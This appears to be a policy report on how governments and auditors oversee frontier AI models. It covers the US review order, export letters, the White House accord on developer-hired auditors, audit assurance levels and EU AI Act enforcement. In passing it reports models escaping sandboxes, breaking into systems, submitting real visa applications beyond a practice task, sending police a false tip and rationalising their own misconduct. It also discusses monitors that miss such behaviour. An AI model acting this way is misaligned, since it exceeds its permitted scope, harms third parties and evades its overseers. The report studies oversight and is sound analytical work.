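1. Officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides after consulting others whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
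2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Each step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. On paper, the government can therefore examine a model but has no power to block its release.

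The 30-day period runs up to the release to partners, which comes before the public release. Suppose Larkfield were an American company and had kept to its original dates for Heron, releasing it to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The review could then begin on 2 August, three weeks after the company had started using Heron internally. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model could be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon, or inclined to deceive its developer, without being covered.

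Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is over the threshold. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order also doesn't define a covered model or provide new money, and that the review will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

The order also changed the centre's position. In May, NIST had described the centre as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. Four weeks later, the order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the centre.

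### The export letters

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that ruled out licences, the administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. A letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

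The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the background to the letter. According to public reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The department relied on export control law, which requires companies to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad. It had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of its advisory opinions hold that remote access to cloud software is not an export.

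Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

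### A framework that only participants may read

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary framework. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went through it with leading AI companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

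Most public information about the framework comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints. A mix of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge.

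If those reports are right, the framework only tests models before release. It would not have caught Heron's change of behaviour in June, when Larkfield could still have gone back to an earlier checkpoint without losing much work. But it may go further than the British or Chinese arrangements by restricting internal use for up to 30 days, at least for developers that agree to the review. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees have limited use of it.

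Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their makers would avoid the delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. This would also exclude the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers who knew the questions could train their models to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on which models count, how long a review lasts or who may be a trusted partner. Keeping these rules secret also works against the framework's purpose. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer for a review whose terms they don't know. By September, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published, according to Stan's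 *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

### Has voluntary review become approval?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, makes the fullest argument for that view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is not among the administration's usual opponents, favoured voluntary testing in May, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded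 in June that developers now needed permission in practice.

| | The order as written | What happened in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers submit models? | No | No known legal duty, but OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government |
| Can the government hold up a release? | No | OpenAI limited its launch on request; Commerce forced two released models offline |
| What is the standard? | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | Unpublished |
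| How long may it take? | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | 12 days from the limited launch of GPT-5.6 to the reported green light |
| Can a developer appeal? | The order creates no enforceable rights | A customer sued over the export letter |

The evidence suggests the review is a little weaker than "licensing", but for the few companies at the frontier it works as approval whenever the government chooses to treat it that way. A legal order led Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale, and OpenAI delayed a launch because officials asked. Such a request is hard to turn down two weeks after a rival has had to withdraw its best models. There is no public case of the government refusing a model under the August framework, but the rules and results are secret, so outsiders might not hear of one.

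This is worse for everyone than the approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell describe. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants and when it will answer. The government can similarly delay an AI developer's release, but without a published standard, and the public can't tell whether it allowed a model's release because the model was safe or because it favoured the developer.

The legal basis is also narrow. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing through the order, because that requires a statute and the order cites none. The export letters avoided this problem because they were issued under a different law, but that law was made to keep technology from foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could obey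 a similar letter and keep serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

### The case for keeping review voluntary

Before any of this happened, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) had set out how a voluntary review could work under existing law. Developers would give the centre access to models with materially new abilities, and CISA would fund help for those who had to defend against them. Developers would benefit by avoiding public anger and perhaps heavier rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a few weeks' notice before release requires no new legislation, and warns that later administrations will use any regulatory choke point as a tool of political power.

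The practical part of this case is sound, since the centre had done more than 40 evaluations by agreement. But cooperation depends on trust, which the June letters damaged. A cyber law expert quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would work with the government if it believed inaccurate tests could lead to such drastic action.

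The warning about political power is harder to use in defence of the present arrangement, because the Center for American Progress raises the same concern about the "voluntary" framework. Without public rules, it says, a president could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the export letter arrived, though it accepts that the letter may have been legitimate and that another administration might have sent one.

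A review is voluntary only if a developer can decline it without being punished. The government could guarantee that only by promising not to use its other powers against unreviewed models, and no government would keep that promise if it thought a model could bring down a power grid. Officials will act in an emergency anyway, so it is more useful to ask whether they would do so under rules that a court can check. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Several bills would give the centre or a new regulator such powers. Although a statute would give every later president the same power, which is the danger the James Madison Institute describes, it could at least define the power's purpose.

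### Closer to the White House

The centre also lost two directors while its formal role was shrinking. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director as well.

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's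 officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This is plausible because so many agencies share the review. Some outsiders also think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House didn't answer specific questions and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

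Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that they have, but outsiders have lost their main means of checking because the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress was already asking why in August, before the centre moved to the White House, so the move can't have been the original cause. The British institute is also part of a government department, but its published reports, including one on its own failure in July, let outsiders judge its work.

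### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the order that would keep its basic design. The paper objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake.

Its first proposal is that the defence department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These non-profit bodies work mainly for the government, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when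 authorising cloud services for federal use.

Under the second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a water company could then see whether it qualified, and it would be harder to exclude one for political reasons.

The case for publishing the criteria is strong, because it would take little effort and reveal no secrets about the benchmark. The assessors would solve less of the problem. The federation admits that another layer of review takes time, and the whole window is only 30 days. The research centres are independent of the developers but not of the defence department, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. The department is also a customer, and three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced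 models broadly available to their own staff. An assessor that depends on the department for work might find it awkward to report that the NSA had misjudged a model the department wanted to use.

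## The White House accord and auditors hired by developers

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration turned to another kind of outside check, auditors hired by the developers. On 29 September the president and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, usually called the accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both have safety frameworks and Microsoft had agreed in May to let the US centre test its models.

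Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describe the terms. Each company commits to four things:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
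2. internal staff with enough authority to oversee those controls;
3. an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work;
4. a committee of its board, which reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text leaves open whether the four steps could later become law, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. But Congress was deadlocked, so without the accord there would probably have been no federal commitment to audits in September.

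### The task force and its dates

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. His deputies are Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

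The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company should do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop anything |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
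| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the six sets of standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | What the committee must do about a bad report |

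Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to check, which is a little odd. An auditor hired this early can point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be judging its own work.

The board committees may also have little to review in January. If the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, they end around 12 February, six weeks after the deadline for hiring auditors. A serious audit of a whole company could easily take longer than that, so the task force may have to report before it has seen a finished audit.

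### What the accord leaves out

The accord sets no consequences for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. None of its four commitments makes the use or release of a model depend on what the auditor finds. Larkfield could hire an auditor, receive a report in March that Heron escapes from sandboxes, show the report to its board and keep using Heron without breaking the accord.

The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, which could cover a false public claim about an audit. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

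The accord doesn't define an adequate auditor, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it names none. A company could satisfy the wording by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that its policies exist, or a specialist laboratory to attack its models for three months. Some technology auditors have complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, and established auditors would gain from rules that keep newcomers out. But the argument about undercutting is sound, because a buyer who only needs a certificate will choose the cheapest and quickest one.

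### The October rule on incidents

On 9 October, less than two weeks after the signing, the task force announced that developers must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model under test had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

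*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement in which the task force says reporting "is not optional" and calls it a national security obligation. The statement cites no statute and sets no penalty. The only legal basis it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord. The administration applies the duty to every AI company, including those that signed no agreement.

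The rule is very weak as law, but a frontier developer would be unwise to ignore it, because in June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter, which few people had thought it could do. A smaller company, or one with no product the government could restrict, has less to fear.

The rule also works only if the developer notices the incident. Anthropic found these incidents in late September, about four months after the first application, and told the State Department on 8 October. The statement doesn't define "immediately", which could reasonably mean within hours of discovery or after an internal investigation. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael to design a reporting process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training.

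The statement also doesn't require developers to keep evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) makes the same criticism of state laws, which require reports of safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what the developer must preserve. This evidence matters because it can let investigators replay an incident. The British institute could replay Mythos 5's attack on a software project because it had the model's working summary from just before the attack. Nobody can do this if the developer has deleted the logs or changed the model.

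According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Some relief makes sense, because a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to look hard for incidents. The relief should cover honest reporting but not any carelessness that caused the incident.

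### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) predates the accord and contains the fullest design for private audits. It defines an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and judges the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several contributors work for bodies that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they too have an interest in the growth of auditing.

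Their audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, including a model that pursues the wrong goal;
- theft of models or user data, and tampering with them;
- harmful social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

For each of these, the auditor examines the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Suppose Heron refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. Larkfield's overall risk could still be high if forty employees can copy the weights, or if a less careful version of Heron runs unmonitored inside the company. An auditor would therefore also look at the computing hardware and who makes decisions about safety.

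Auditors need several kinds of access for this, which may include the model's internals, details of its training, minutes of the meetings that approved it, and interviews with staff. They may also need records of how the company divides its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

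Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This is risky if the summariser is the model under audit or a close relative. Mythos 5's reasoning contained excuses for its own misconduct, and a summary could repeat them. Auditors would at least need to check a random sample of summaries against the originals.

Because models keep changing, Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automatic checks for things that change daily. An auditor's approval of Heron's 14 June checkpoint, for example, would expire once further training had substantially changed the model. The accord sets only one-time deadlines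 and does not provide for repeating any of the work.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column here shows how they apply to Heron's failed gate in July.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor relies on | What it might establish about Heron |
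|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI | Largely what the company provides, mainly about one system | The version that Larkfield supplied escapes in 3 of 40 runs |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More non-public information, less trust in company statements, a view of the whole company | The faulty coding tasks are the likely cause, and managers followed their own rules |
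| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and processes | No other model in use at Larkfield learned from the same tasks |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Larkfield did not substitute a cleaner checkpoint or hide other escapes |

The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 is large. At AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes, careless claims and some lies, but a determined company could still conceal a model or edit its logs. That may be enough for an ordinary commercial customer, but probably not for a rival asked to pause its own training, which would want to know that the audited company wasn't still training in secret.

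The accord doesn't mention an audit level, so the public won't be able to tell from the word "audited" whether the auditor read a policy document or spent months inside the company. The task force could improve the accord with little effort by asking each signatory to state the level of its audit and publish a summary. Brundage and colleagues already expect auditors to publish redacted reports and give the full version to the board and, in some cases, to regulators.

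### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and can decline to renew the contract after an unfavorable report, unless the contract prevents this. Companies hire their financial auditors in roughly the same way, and the arrangement could work, but the auditor's incentive to report favorably needs attention.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in Heron. If it reports the fault, it expects to lose Larkfield as a client, which would cost it $20 million in future fees. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the fault will come to light and cost it $50 million in lost business elsewhere. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × $50 million, or $5 million, so an auditor that cared only about money would keep quiet. The rules have to work even for auditors like this, though many auditors care about more than money.

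Three things could change this calculation. A fixed contract that Larkfield cannot cancel would reduce the fees the auditor risks by being honest. If only $3 million were at risk, honesty would cost less than silence. Someone could also re-examine a share of all audits. If that raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected cost of silence would be $25 million, more than the fees. Or an authority could take away a dishonest auditor's accreditation, so that discovery would cost the auditor far more than $50 million.

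Brundage and colleagues propose measures of all three kinds. They want standard terms of engagement and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers.

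A company may also shop for a favourable auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of missing the fault, independently of the others. If Larkfield consults three auditors privately and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting at least one clean report rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A public register of every audit a company commissions, including abandoned ones, would make this much harder.

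| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord, as it stands | The company | The company | The auditor depends on its client |
| Independent board committee | Directors outside management | The company | Directors also answer to shareholders |
| Assignment from an accredited list | A public or supervised body | All developers, through a levy | The body can be captured or slow |
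| Insurer's audit | The insurer | The insurer, through premiums | Insurers care about losses they would have to cover |

Assigning auditors from an accredited list looks best for the few companies at the frontier, because the companies could then neither choose nor dismiss their auditors. This would probably require a statute. Until there is one, an independent board committee at each company could hire the auditor, receive its reports directly and publish the reasons for any dismissal. The companies are already supposed to have such committees meeting by the end of January.

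Finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them properly. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, so a long waiting period before they can audit would protect independence but shrink an already small profession. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, so that smaller firms could combine their skills. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and funding for research and trial audits to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible. Demand for audits would come partly from government purchasing rules and partly from insurers, once governments settle which AI risks ordinary policies may exclude.

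All this will take years, so six companies trying to hire auditors in the four weeks after 3 December will have to choose from existing auditors.

### When the auditor sees more than the public

Readers may misunderstand an auditor's reassuring conclusion even if the auditor is capable and independent. Suppose Larkfield argues in a published report that Heron is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own. Larkfield shows the auditor the full argument, along with several examples of misconduct that it left out of the public version.

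The auditor agrees that the risk is low, but mainly because Heron isn't yet capable enough to do much harm. It is less confident in Larkfield's safeguards and doubts that Larkfield's tests would have caught a more dangerous model.

The reason a risk estimate is low affects how long anyone can rely on it. A stronger model might still be fairly safe if good safeguards keep the risk low. But if the risk is low because the model's abilities are weak, the estimate becomes less reliable as those abilities grow, and a finding about Heron is weak evidence about its successor.

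Suppose the withheld examples also show that Larkfield's monitors missed some of the misconduct. People who read only the public report would then trust the monitoring too much, even though the report's overall conclusion is right. Larkfield may have good reason to withhold the examples, since details of a monitoring failure can help someone repeat it. The auditor could still warn the public, without giving the details, that the monitoring is weaker than it looks, but only if its contract lets it publish an unflattering conclusion.

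A review like this would probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor has important non-public evidence, but it is judging a report that Larkfield wrote. It can also only give its opinion, since nothing in the accord requires Larkfield to change how it uses Heron if the auditor finds Larkfield's argument poorly supported.

### Employees who talk to auditors

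Reviewers such as METR depend on developers' employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October, ten days after its president signed the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about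 the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders couldn't settle such a dispute without knowing what was in the files and what the researcher had permission to share. Both sides could be partly right, since a company has legitimate secrets, and an employee who gives a reviewer unreleased code or customers' data may break a reasonable rule while trying to do useful work. But if the company alone decides afterwards which contacts were proper, its staff will tell reviewers as little as possible, and interviews will lose much of their value as evidence.

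The contracts that the six companies sign by 31 December could deal with this in advance. Each could specify which employees the auditor may interview without a manager present, what they may discuss and how they can hand over documents securely. It could also forbid the company from punishing anyone for answering within those limits, and send disputes to the board committee or an outside arbitrator. An employee who gave the auditor something outside those limits could still face discipline, but under a rule that existed before the conversation.

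## The European Union's AI Act

The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor and decide what to do about the findings. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets a public authority demand a developer's documents, test its models and fine it. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, Bertuzzi (2026) recounts that the law was at first meant to cover only applications of AI. Lawmakers added the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

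The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models through its AI Office. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to new models sold in the EU, including those from foreign companies, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### Which models face the strictest duties

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

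Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If Heron has 200 billion weights and Larkfield trains it on 20 trillion tokens, pre-training takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning adds to the total.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. If Larkfield approves its plan for Heron on 11 January 2027, it must notify the Commission by 25 January, a week before pre-training begins. Officials would not learn about Heron that early under either China's filing system or the American framework.

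The developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't convinced, the strict duties apply. A developer might succeed if, for example, its training run used 2 × 10^25 operations but went wrong and produced a model far weaker than those already on sale.

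The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, which is useful because a fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models as algorithms improve. The developer of a designated model must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 sets four duties for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

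The Safety and Security chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice explains how to meet the four duties. Most leading Western developers have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory, so Meta has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

| Step | What the Code asks of the developer | Heron, on Larkfield's original dates |
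|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write down how it will assess risks, when it will test and which risks it will accept, within four weeks of notifying the Commission | By 22 February |
| Tests along the way | Run lighter, often automated tests at points it has chosen, such as dates, amounts of compute or stages of development | The fortnightly conduct tests could count |
| Full assessment | Identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and if not, reduce them and assess again | Before 1 October |
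| Outside evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, with two exceptions | September |
| Model Report | Explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | By 1 October |
| After release | Monitor the model, update the report and report serious incidents | From 1 October |

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. This list is much broader than the American benchmark, which covers only hacking.

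A signatory decides which risks are acceptable by sorting them into tiers. It must define the tiers in measurable terms, mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, that this condition applies throughout the model's lifecycle.

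Under the Code, developers promise to stop development if the risk is too high and safeguards can't reduce it, much like the promise Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. But the developer chooses the tiers and judges the results. After Heron's escapes, Larkfield could decide that three in 40 is acceptable when a second barrier holds. It would have to justify that decision to the AI Office in its report, which is more than the accord requires.

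A developer must use outside evaluators unless its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or unless it searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception sensibly saves testers for new dangers. The second is riskier because qualified evaluators are few and a developer has little reason to search hard. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as evidence of a proper search. A developer that finds nobody must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

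In the Model Report, the developer has to describe how it has used the model, including to build or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some view of internal use. But the report is due only when the model goes on sale, and a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Larkfield could sell Heron on 1 October and deliver the full report on 22 October. The AI Office could then act on the report, but Heron would already be in use.

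Unlike the White House's October rule, the Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so, like the White House's rule, they don't cover incidents that go unnoticed.

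### What the Commission can do

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk applications until December 2027 or later. The amendment did not change the compute threshold or the Commission's powers over model developers.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand the developer's documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | It must state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline |
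| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an interface or to source code | It must consult a board of member states, and must either lack sufficient information or be investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, restrict sales, or have the model withdrawn or recalled | It can require safeguards against systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised serious concern |
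| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer can respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The calculation uses the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1% of its current turnover.

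Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but it oddly omits the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission could fine Larkfield for neglecting those duties. To make Larkfield install better containment, however, the Commission would probably have to evaluate Heron first, which takes far more expertise than reading a report.

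Article 93 also does not explicitly give the Commission the power to stop a training run. The Commission might be able to require a pause as a safeguard, but its explicit powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern the model's availability on the market.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test was the break-ins by models at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether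 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and the Commission's response that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU, which could matter legally because the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU's market and people.

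The dates may also make it harder to impose a fine. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes that the powers arrived days after the first reported case, the attack on Hugging Face. The duties already applied in July, but OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for events that predate the power to fine. A failure to fix the containment after 2 August would be easier to punish.

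### Are tests before release beyond the law?

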